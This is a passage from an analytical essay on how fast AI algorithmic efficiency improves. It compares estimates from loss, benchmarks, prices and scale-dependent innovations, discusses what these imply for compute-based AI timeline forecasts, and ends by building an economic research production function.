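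The method's one clear advantage for forecasting is that it estimates something much closer to frontier progress than the fixed-score methods do. Since b measures capability at a given amount of compute, its yearly rise estimates how much better models would have become if compute had stayed constant. The estimate still assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

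### The cheapest model at each score

Scher measured catch-up progress the most directly, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then drew a line through these models. The slope of the line shows how quickly the required compute fell.

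The slopes vary enormously by threshold, from 8.6x a year at 20 points, based on eight record-setting models over 28 months, to about 30,000x at 45 points, based on six models over seven months. Scher weighted the thresholds by his own judgement and averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, which gave 57x a year. The median, 16x, is the safer summary because the 45-point threshold accounts for most of the gap between the two figures. Leaving that threshold out and keeping his other weights would lower the average to about 25x.

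Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model sets the starting point, the next model to match it will appear to be a large gain in efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought the method unreliable because its results vary so widely and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much.

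His worry about starting points applies to particular cases even if it doesn't explain the overall result. Grok 3 was the first model above 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The difference arose because Anthropic had better methods than xAI, not because the field made a year's worth of discoveries that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example in which GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with a fifth of the compute. Carelessly treating that as a monthly rate of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

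A comparison within one company avoids this problem. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before it answers. The Qwen3 model came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40x a year. But it writes much longer answers, so users need more compute to run it, which offsets some of what Alibaba saved in training.

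After weighing this against other work, Scher estimated catch-up progress at 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Taking Scher's data at face value, Shah predicted a fall of about 13x over the following year on the same measure, but he expected the measure to overstate real catch-up progress. Both thought 3x was too low.

### Prices as a substitute for compute

Companies often keep training compute secret, but they have to publish what they charge. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running whole benchmarks. Counting the whole benchmark matters because reasoning models can be cheap per word and still expensive per answer. They then fitted

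ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

so that β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where equal steps are harder to achieve. They fitted it to models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them.

For these models, the price of a given score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7x on a set of competition mathematics problems. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition keeps their price close to cost. This lowered the figures to 4.6x and 4.7x. They then divided by 1.43 to account for hardware getting 30% cheaper each year, which left 3.2x for science and 3.3x for mathematics, with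 90% intervals of about 1.5–7x and 1.4–8x.

The result depends on which models are counted. Including all open-weight models, instead of only the best-value ones, lowered the mathematics figure to 1.9x and the science figure to 0.85x. A science figure below 1x means that the price of a given score still fell, by about 1.2x a year, but by less than cheaper hardware alone should have lowered it. The paper reasonably suggests that many developers were aiming at other things, such as speed. The 3x figure therefore describes the best-value models, not models in general. Prices also fell much faster for better models, by 31x a year for the group with the highest science scores and 1.7x for the group with the lowest.

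The agreement between this 3x and the 3x from language-model loss is mostly a coincidence, because the price figure measures the compute needed to run a model and the loss figure measures the compute needed to train one. If every developer chose the model size that makes best use of a training budget, the compute needed to run a model would grow with the square root of training compute, so a 3x fall in the first would correspond to a 9x fall in the second. In practice, developers train small models for much longer than this rule suggests, because small models take less compute to run, so no fixed conversion exists.

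### Why the figures disagree

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger, better one, accounts for much of the gap between catch-up and frontier progress. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of training compute normally leave out the compute used to build the larger model, so the smaller one looks extremely efficient. Distillation helps followers reach a known level with little compute, but developers at the frontier have no better model to distil.

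Whether to include distilled models depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate because they wanted to know what compute achieves in frontier models. Scher included them, arguing that developers who are catching up will use existing models, so the effect of distillation is part of what he set out to measure. Both choices are sensible but hard to apply, because companies rarely disclose whether they distilled a model. Adding the known distilled models back lowered the Rosetta Stone estimate only from 6x to about 5x, which suggests either that distillation matters less than one might expect or that the original filter missed many distilled models.

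Followers also have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable, and they can often copy published methods. But extra compute may bring smaller and smaller improvements at the frontier, in which case a better method could be worth a very large increase in compute. Frontier progress could therefore in principle be faster than catch-up progress when measured in equivalent compute, so the catch-up rate isn't strictly an upper limit.

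Post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, makes efficiency estimates based on benchmarks higher than those based on loss. Epoch AI's review cites work that estimates a gain of roughly 10x from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, and gains of 5x to 30x from other individual post-training techniques. These are one-time gains, so turning them into a yearly rate requires knowing how often developers find new ones. Companies publish very little about how much compute they use for post-training. Scher believes it is under 10% of pretraining compute for most models in his data, with Grok 4 as an exception. If that share has been rising, some of the estimated efficiency gain is actually growth in compute.

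Compute spent on answering questions causes a similar error. A model that reasons for longer gets a higher score with the same training compute, and all of the training-based methods count the difference as better software. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast over time once they held the cost of running the test constant. The slowdown was smaller for mathematics and programming, at roughly 15 to 20%. Learning to use long reasoning well is a software advance, so removing the whole effect would be wrong, but a forecaster who counts all of it should remember that the reasoning costs money every time the model is used.

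Better data explain another part of the gap. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered, purpose-written and machine-generated text, much of it aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. This greatly raises benchmark scores but barely changes how well a model predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Developers may also just be training for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies advertise with benchmarks they don't. Models measured 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, a difference that equals less than three months of frontier progress and could be due to chance. The check can't rule out a bias shared by all benchmarks, such as overrepresenting short, clearly marked problems.

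All of these problems would be easier to handle if the leading companies disclosed their training compute. Because they mostly don't, analyses rely heavily on openly released models. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no reliable estimate of o1's compute, so the analysis started from Grok 3. Errors in the estimates also distort the results, because a method that looks for the lowest compute at each score tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. A few such errors led an early version of Scher's analysis to give a gain of about 200x a year.

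Simpler comparisons give lower estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's review uses this pair to estimate an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work on time horizons, also covered in the review, gives 3x with an interval of 2x to 40x. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says the guess might change from day to day, which seems reasonable given the evidence.

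### What the headline rates contain

A 10x yearly gain would mean that methods improved a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024, though the two models are not that different in design. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) asks what could have produced such numbers. He studies the safety of brain-like AI and says he is no expert on training language models, but his breakdown is useful because it separates factors that a single yearly rate combines.

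The first part is improvement in the core learning algorithm, such as the network's design and the procedure for adjusting it. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was a very large advance when it replaced older designs in 2017–2018. In 2022, researchers corrected a mistake in how they balanced model size against training data. Apart from these two changes, Byrnes estimates that better core algorithms have improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 1.3x a year. He multiplies rough figures: 2x to 3x for networks that activate only some of their parts for each word, under 1.5x for five smaller changes together, and perhaps 2x for everything else.

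His second category is methods that let a model handle long documents, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is engineering for particular hardware, which takes constant effort but can yield only limited gains, since no chip can exceed its rated performance. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The last is changes such as training on human feedback, tool use and image handling, which he thinks are not well described in terms of efficiency.

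He then applies this to three well-known rates. He argues that the 3x a year from language-model loss comes mostly from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, whose benefits grow with scale, so the figure kept rising as developers added compute even when they discovered little new. He thinks the 3x from prices is real but mainly reflects distillation, in which small models are trained on the outputs of the best models, which improve each year. The third rate, about 4x a year, is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Over seven years, that would compound to about 16,000x, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for algorithms alone.

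He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They may reasonably call this a 1.5x improvement, but compared with before the purchase, the company has more compute and the same efficiency. Someone who multiplies the growth in compute by the engineers' 1.5x counts the same gain twice. A commenter's data support the idea that such work mostly keeps efficiency from falling. Published training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55% of their chips' capacity, with no strong upward trend. Other commenters pointed out that Amodei may also have meant that 4x is the current rate and that progress used to be slower.

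As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2's performance for $73 of computing, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could break down like this:

- 6x from cheaper hardware
- 5x from better learning algorithms
- 2.5x from engineering for the hardware
- 8x from better data

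Only the total and the hardware trend are measured, and he guessed the rest. He estimates that algorithms and data together reduced the required operations by 40x, or about 1.7x a year, and algorithms alone by about 1.3x a year. The 1.7x happens to equal the rate for matching AlexNet's performance, which was also an old and undemanding target.

Critics mostly argued that Byrnes's figure for core algorithms was too low. One listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that he had not considered, including a training procedure the critic credited with a 2x gain on its own. Byrnes raised his estimate in the second version. Another critic said that training on feedback and reasoning does belong in an efficiency measure, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. That criticism is right for a timeline model, because effective compute counts gains from data as well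 as algorithms. The 1.3x figure covers only some of those gains.

The breakdown of gains by source matters more for extrapolation. Gains from hardware engineering have a limit, distillation requires building a better teacher model first, and spending on expert-written data has to keep growing. A forecaster who extends a 6x or 10x trend assumes that this mix of sources will keep producing gains at the same total rate, which none of the measurements directly supports.

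### From rates to shares of progress

The table converts each of these rates into a software share, using the logarithmic formula given earlier, so that they can be compared with the equal-share assumption. Logarithms are appropriate if each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same improvement, as the straight-line relation in the Rosetta Stone paper assumes. The table uses compute growth of 4.6x a year, and its last column repeats the earlier 60-month calculation for the original AI 2027 loop at each share.

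| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Software share | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithms only | 1.3x | 15% | 45 |
| Language-model loss, low end | 1.5x | 21% | 42 |
| Language-model loss, central | 3x | 42% | 34 |
| Equal shares | 4.6x | 50% | 31 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6x | 54% | 30 |
| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review | 10x | 60% | 29 |
| Scher, median | 16x | 64% | 28 |
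| Scher, weighted average | 57x | 73% | 27 |

Whether the true rate of efficiency gain is 3x or 16x a year makes little difference to this model. Going from 3x to 16x raises efficiency's share of progress only from 42% to 64% and moves the forecast by less than six months. A rate of 1.5x a year would matter more, because the same progress would take almost a year longer than with equal shares.

The Rosetta Stone results also allow a more direct estimate of the share of capability gains that would have happened with compute held constant. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Based on the rise in b, the three Llama families give gains at constant compute of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40 units a year, or 47, 55 and 73% of the total. The slope from all models together gives a share of 38%. Allowing for the full uncertainty, Ho and colleagues put the gain at constant compute between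 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or 18 to 91% of the total.

In their 2024 work on loss, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This method attributed only 5 to 40% of progress to software, with a lower share in later years. Ho told Lifland that he didn't have much confidence in the decline, and the estimates are also limited by the weaknesses of the underlying data. Still, the result shows that the "half of progress" figure depends partly on how one divides the credit.

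Efficiency's share of progress depends as much on compute growth as on the efficiency gain. The 4.6x figure is a trend over several years, and Epoch AI's review notes that models improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute. If compute had grown only 2x a year, a 3x efficiency gain would account for 61% of progress instead of 42%. A share that is correct for 2024 could therefore be quite wrong for 2026, even if efficiency gains continued at the same pace.

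An equal split is therefore a reasonable central guess, since most benchmark-based estimates put software's share somewhat above half and the loss-based ones somewhat below. Johnson's doubt about a sustained 4.6x a year has less support than in early 2025, at least for catch-up progress, where 3x now looks too low to nearly everyone who has examined recent models. His complaint about the evidence still applies to frontier progress, where the best available estimate relies on twelve models from one company.

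## Whether the gains depend on growing compute

A timeline model that treats efficiency and compute as separate trends assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The Rosetta Stone estimate by Ho and colleagues relies on this assumption, but they noted that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If savings grow with scale, part of the measured efficiency trend comes from compute growth and would slow if compute growth slowed.

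### Parallel and diverging curves

A scaling curve shows how a model's loss falls as training compute rises. For language models it usually follows a power law:

L − E = A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and a are constants that researchers fit to training runs. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a is its steepness.

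If a new method changes A but leaves a alone, the old and new lines are parallel. A method that halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP then also halves it at 10^25. If the new method has a larger a, the lines spread apart, and the saving grows with scale. Such a method is a scale-dependent innovation. Setting the two losses equal gives the size of the saving:

efficiency gain = (A_old ÷ A_new)^(1 ÷ a_old) × C^(a_new ÷ a_old − 1)

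C is the compute used with the new method. When the two exponents are equal, the last power is zero, so the formula no longer depends on compute.

Most researchers expected new methods to change only the constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the main innovations in language models up to 2023. Hans Gundlach also led the study of AI prices, but this paper is about training compute.

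### What the Origin paper found

They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and put older components back one at a time. For each version they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of those adjustments, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
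|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network | Normalising after each block | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a procedure for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |

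Multiplying these separate gains overstates their total. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate the original Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate results gave an expected efficiency loss of 3.55x, but the loss was only 1.33x on the fitted curves. It was 2.7x in individual training runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that older components work better with each other than they do inside a modern design.

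Next they compared whole scaling curves by training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design for language models before the Transformer, processes text one piece at a time while updating an internal memory. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent much more than years of refinement to the Transformer did. By the formula above, the 2017-style Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.33. For the modern Transformer, Epoch AI's review gives an advantage of 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16.

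The other scale-dependent change was the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 work behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model implied a more even split, roughly 2.8 times the size and 3.5 times the data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the Kaplan advice would waste by assuming the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, without testing this in training runs. The two recommendations perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023, the newer one is 3.7x more efficient, and at 2 × 10^23 the same formula gives about 9x.

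Extending the curves to 2023 gives this reconstruction:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The scale-invariant row combines the measured 1.33x with a 2x estimate from other research for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each piece of text. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the log gain. The total gain is 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate from language-model loss that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is higher, at 2.8x a year, or 22,000x in all. The total was 6,930x in an earlier version of the paper, and their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still gives that figure.

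The gains are far smaller at small scale. At a loss of 5.3, all the tested changes together give a gain of 7.9x. Multiplying this by rough estimates of the gains from mixture-of-experts, better datasets and better tokenization gives about 76x.

The 88% share covers everything the two scale-dependent changes contributed, including what the Transformer already saved when it was introduced, so it doesn't mean that compute growth caused 88% of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's earlier numbers to better estimate the effect of compute growth. Efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155x if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. On a log scale, about half of the gain remains without compute growth.

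However, most of the remaining half comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. At 10^18 FLOP, the fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of roughly 60x. That leaves about 2.5x for everything else over eight years, or 1.12x a year.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale-dependent innovations also make the measured rate depend on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the design. Measured against an LSTM of equal performance, efficiency rises about 63% a year, because each new model saves compute by a larger factor than the last. The saving over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, so efficiency measured against that reference doesn't rise.

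Both measurements are correct, and the models are the same. The 63% describes how badly an LSTM would do at each new scale, which doesn't matter in practice to a company that stopped using LSTMs years ago. A forecaster could therefore measure fast efficiency growth from an old baseline indefinitely, even if nobody improved on the current method.

This can lead forecasters who use effective compute to double-count. Suppose a forecaster measures efficiency growth against LSTMs, adds it to compute growth, and then uses a scaling curve for Transformers to convert the result into lower loss. The Transformer's steeper slope is then counted in both the efficiency gain and the curve. Effective compute measured in LSTM terms must be converted to loss with the LSTM's curve, which gives exactly the loss that the larger Transformer would reach.

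### A trend without discoveries

A simple case shows how compute growth alone can produce an efficiency trend. Suppose a new method's advantage over the old one grows as compute to the power 0.2, and training compute grows 4.6x a year. Measured efficiency then rises by

4.6^0.2 ≈ 1.36x a year

although nobody has discovered anything since the method was introduced. Now suppose compute stops growing after five years, and a forecaster extends the trend anyway. All values are relative to year 0.

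| Year | Training compute | Actual efficiency gain | Gain if the trend is extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6x | 1.36x | 1.36x |
| 3 | 97x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| 5 | 2,060x | 4.6x | 4.6x |
| 6 | 2,060x | 4.6x | 6.2x |
| 8 | 2,060x | 4.6x | 11x |
| 10 | 2,060x | 4.6x | 21x |

If compute stops growing, the method's advantage stays at 4.6x. If compute growth slowed to 2.1x a year, efficiency would rise about 1.16x a year. A steady stream of discoveries would fit the first five years of data equally well, so a forecaster looking only at the trend would have no warning that the gains depend on growing compute.

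With the exponent of 0.33 from the LSTM comparison, the same compute growth produces an efficiency gain of about 65% a year, close to the 63% that Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

### Weak points and later evidence

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the paper. According to Epoch AI's review, the training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so reaching 10^23 means extending the curves by five orders of magnitude or more. The review calls this heroic, since the slopes might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. With the other fitted constant held fixed instead, which also distorts the curves in the range that was measured, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. The two scale-dependent changes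 accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding about where progress came from is much firmer than any estimate of the total.

Poor tuning can also make a slope wrong. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The measured gap could also be too small, because the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (pieces of text) and part of the Transformer's advantage comes from using longer ones. The Transformer exponent does agree with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found using the same way of splitting text.

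Newer work at larger scale supports the idea that a method can change the slope. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models that gain layers partway through training, and tuned each design separately. The best version needed 1.55x less compute than a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8x less at 1.2 × 10^21. The larger run fell on the fitted curve, even though it used eight times more compute than any run used to fit it. They project a gain of 2.7x at 10^25. These figures imply that the gain grows as compute to the power of only about 0.05, which would add less than 10% a year to measured efficiency at the usual rate of compute growth. This effect is much weaker than in the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

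Some gains shrink with scale instead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best alternatives to AdamW were only 1.1x faster for models with 1.2 billion parameters, though the gains were larger for smaller models. Much of the speedup that earlier papers reported came from badly tuned baselines. Chen and colleagues cite later results in which Muon, one of these alternatives, improves efficiency by 40% at every scale when tuned correctly. The gains from a method can therefore appear to change with scale or stay constant, depending on how carefully researchers tune it.

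Mixture-of-experts probably belongs with the scale-dependent methods. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10^20, with the advantage still growing in both. A commenter under *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the post that announced the paper, derived 3x to 6x from another study, depending on what fraction of the model is active. He argued that many comparisons understate the gain because these models need more data than ordinary ones to perform best. Replacing the paper's 2x with 7x would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000x and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. It would also close most of the remaining gap to 22,000x.

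The largest omission is data, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, which can't show the benefit of training on better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a gain of 12x and better recipes gave 3.7x. Replacing both gave about 15x, or 1.57x a year, well short of the 44x expected from multiplying the separate gains.

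This experiment partly confirms the Origin paper, because recipes improved only 1.24x a year at a fixed small scale once the Transformer was in use. But it also shows that efficiency kept rising without compute growth, mostly because of data. It is unclear whether that would hold at the frontier. A small model needs carefully selected training data, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helps at low compute and hurts at high compute. Most of the datasets were also different selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text.

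Neither experiment covers post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains. Forethought thinks that training models to reason by reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward success, and small models level off at much lower performance. It acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Recent progress without much growth in training compute is evidence against strong dependence. In Epoch AI's review, Ho attributes this progress more to better data than to scale-dependent methods, though he thinks neither explanation fully accounts for the measured rates.

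### Carrying the past rate forward

Claim (b) was that the past rate of efficiency gains will continue alongside compute growth. As long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace, scale-dependence alone is no reason to expect the combined trend to slow. Scale-dependence becomes a problem when a model changes only one of the two rates.

The equal-share formula from the AI 2027 model can show how much this matters. Let p be the power with which the advantage of existing methods grows. If efficiency and compute both grow 4.6x a year, a fraction p of the efficiency trend comes from compute growth and the rest from new discoveries. Then

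total rate = [(1 − p) × discovery rate + p × compute rate + compute rate] ÷ 2

where every rate is 1 at the 2024 pace.

| Change from 2024 | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Compute stops growing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| AI makes discoveries five times as fast | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The p = 0 column shows the original assumption. The correction is small for a moderate slowdown in compute growth, which supports Lifland's view that it wouldn't change the overall result much, but it is larger if compute stops growing. The correction also limits how much AI researchers can add, because faster discovery doesn't speed up the part of the trend that comes from using old discoveries at larger scale.

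The right value of p for recent models is unknown, and the LSTM figure is probably too high. The Origin paper undermines the estimate from language-model loss the most, because the data behind that estimate include the switch to Transformers. The benchmark-based estimates of 6x or 16x a year mostly compare Transformers with other Transformers, so the LSTM's shallow slope can't have inflated them, though mixture-of-experts and reasoning training could have.

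A forecaster who wants a rate for a world with constant compute could use Patel and Han's 1.57x a year. Under the same equal-share assumption, overall progress would then continue at about 15% of its 2024 pace after compute stopped growing, instead of the 50% that the separate trends imply. The 15% estimate is probably too low, because the experiment left out post-training and used models far smaller than frontier models.

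Readers of the Origin paper disagreed about whether it should lower expectations for software gains without more hardware. One commenter on the announcement concluded that such gains would be slow, since only two changes had ever mattered much. Another replied that if two changes did so much, nobody can say what a third would do. Forethought develops the second view by suggesting that each new level of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile, so a pause at 10^32 FLOP might leave far more to discover than a pause at 10^27. That is possible, but if each scale has its own useful methods, the rate at which researchers found them at earlier scales is weak evidence about the rate at the next one.

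## Why efficiency might keep pace with compute

Most measurements put the software share near one half, but they don't show why. If efficiency has kept pace with compute only by accident over the past few years, a forecaster has little reason to expect that to continue. One possible explanation, from economic models of research, is that developers pay for compute and for better methods out of the same growing budget. The same models imply that efficiency gains would slow if compute growth slowed, unless AI systems supplied enough research labour to make up for it.

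### The parity argument

A co-author of a 2022 study of computer vision noticed that progress in many fields divides about evenly between using more resources and using them better. The study attributed 40% of the improvement from 2012 to 2022 to better algorithms and 60% to more compute and data. In 1997, chess programs had Elo ratings of about 2,500. The engine Stockfish 8 would reach about 3,000 on a home computer from that year and reaches about 3,400 on 2015 hardware, so software accounts for 500 points of the rise and hardware for 400. Growth in output per worker in China and India also splits roughly evenly between more capital and better use of it, though capital's share is three-quarters in more pessimistic estimates for China.

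The author offered a toy model as a speculative explanation. Performance is a product of factors such as compute and efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Each factor F follows a rule from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research:

growth rate of F = θ × F^(−β) × I^λ

Here I is the investment in that factor and θ is a constant. β describes how much harder further progress becomes as F rises. λ describes how much extra investment speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the investment less than doubles the pace, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work.

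Next, the developer divides the budget so that an extra dollar does equal good wherever it goes. When the budget and all the factors grow exponentially, this rule keeps each factor's share of the budget constant, so every I grows at the budget's own rate, g. F can then grow steadily only if the drag from F^(−β) exactly cancels the push from I^λ:

β × growth rate of F = λ × g

growth rate of F = (λ ÷ β) × g

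The returns to investment, r, equal λ ÷ β. If r is 1, each doubling of the input eventually doubles the factor, and if r is 2, each doubling eventually quadruples the factor. Each factor therefore contributes to progress in proportion to its r, so two factors with equal returns contribute equally.

The author checked this against the US economy. Capital accumulates in proportion to investment, so it has returns of 1. Output rises with capital only to the power of about 0.3, so capital's contribution to output has returns of 0.3. If parity holds, total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain, should also have returns of 0.3. A 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues matches this almost exactly.

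The argument doesn't work where worldwide investment drives one of the factors. Chess programmers, for example, benefited from faster chips that the rest of the world had paid for, so the model can't explain the even split in chess, though chess was one of the cases that suggested the model. The author thinks the argument applies to machine learning because training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved, so developers' own spending accounts for most of the growth. If that spending accumulates like capital, compute has returns of 1, and parity requires software to have returns near 1 too.

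### How well the assumptions fit AI

Higher spending does account for most of the growth in training compute. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw compute of frontier training systems is growing about 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar is growing 1.39x a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives spending growth of about 2.6x a year, which is roughly three-quarters of the growth in compute on a log scale.

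The remaining quarter still matters because the argument ties efficiency to the growth of spending. Using Epoch AI's figure of 4.6x a year for compute growth, spending grows 3.3x a year. Returns of 1 would then give an efficiency gain of 3.3x a year and a software share of 44%, so the theory predicts slightly less than parity even if its assumptions hold.

Developers don't seem to divide their budgets as the derivation requires. If efficiency and compute grow equally fast and compute has a λ of 1, the spending rule gives software research λ times as much money as training runs, where λ is now the value for software. Research then gets no more than training if that λ is 1 or less. Whitfill and colleagues, drawing on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, assume that training takes only about a tenth of research and development compute. Experiments take most of the rest. Companies probably plan ahead,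 because a better method helps every later model, whereas the toy model maximises only the current rate of progress. The mismatch matters little, because any budget with constant shares leads to the same growth rates.

A bigger problem is that the inputs to software research have grown at different rates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7x a year since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and its staff about 2.3x. Software research uses both, so its total input has grown more slowly than compute. Innovations that yield larger gains at larger scales also make efficiency harder to separate from compute, because growing compute directly raises measured efficiency.

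The weakest part of the argument is the claim that software has returns near 1. The author inferred this by assuming parity, so it can't be evidence for parity. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25, based on work on areas such as computer vision and chess. The author cites Davidson's figure of about 2.5 for vision and considers it not far from 1. But if inputs grew equally, returns of 2.5 would give software 71% of progress in vision, while the author's study measured 40%. The author concedes there is no good prior reason for returns to be near 1 and finds none of the other explanations for parity completely satisfactory.

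### A research production function

To separate people from compute, the toy model's single investment term has to become two. A research production function of this kind is:

g_S = θ × S^(−β) × (K^ε × N^(1−ε))^λ

- S is the accumulated efficiency gain, and g_S is its growth rate.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- N is research labour, whether human or AI.
- ε is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. If K rises by 1%, research effort (the part in brackets) rises by ε%.
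- θ, β and λ have the same roles as before.

Suppose K grows at the rate g_K and N at g_N. Research effort then grows at ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_N. As in the toy model, the pace of software progress is steady when diminishing returns cancel this growth:

g_S = r × [ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_N]

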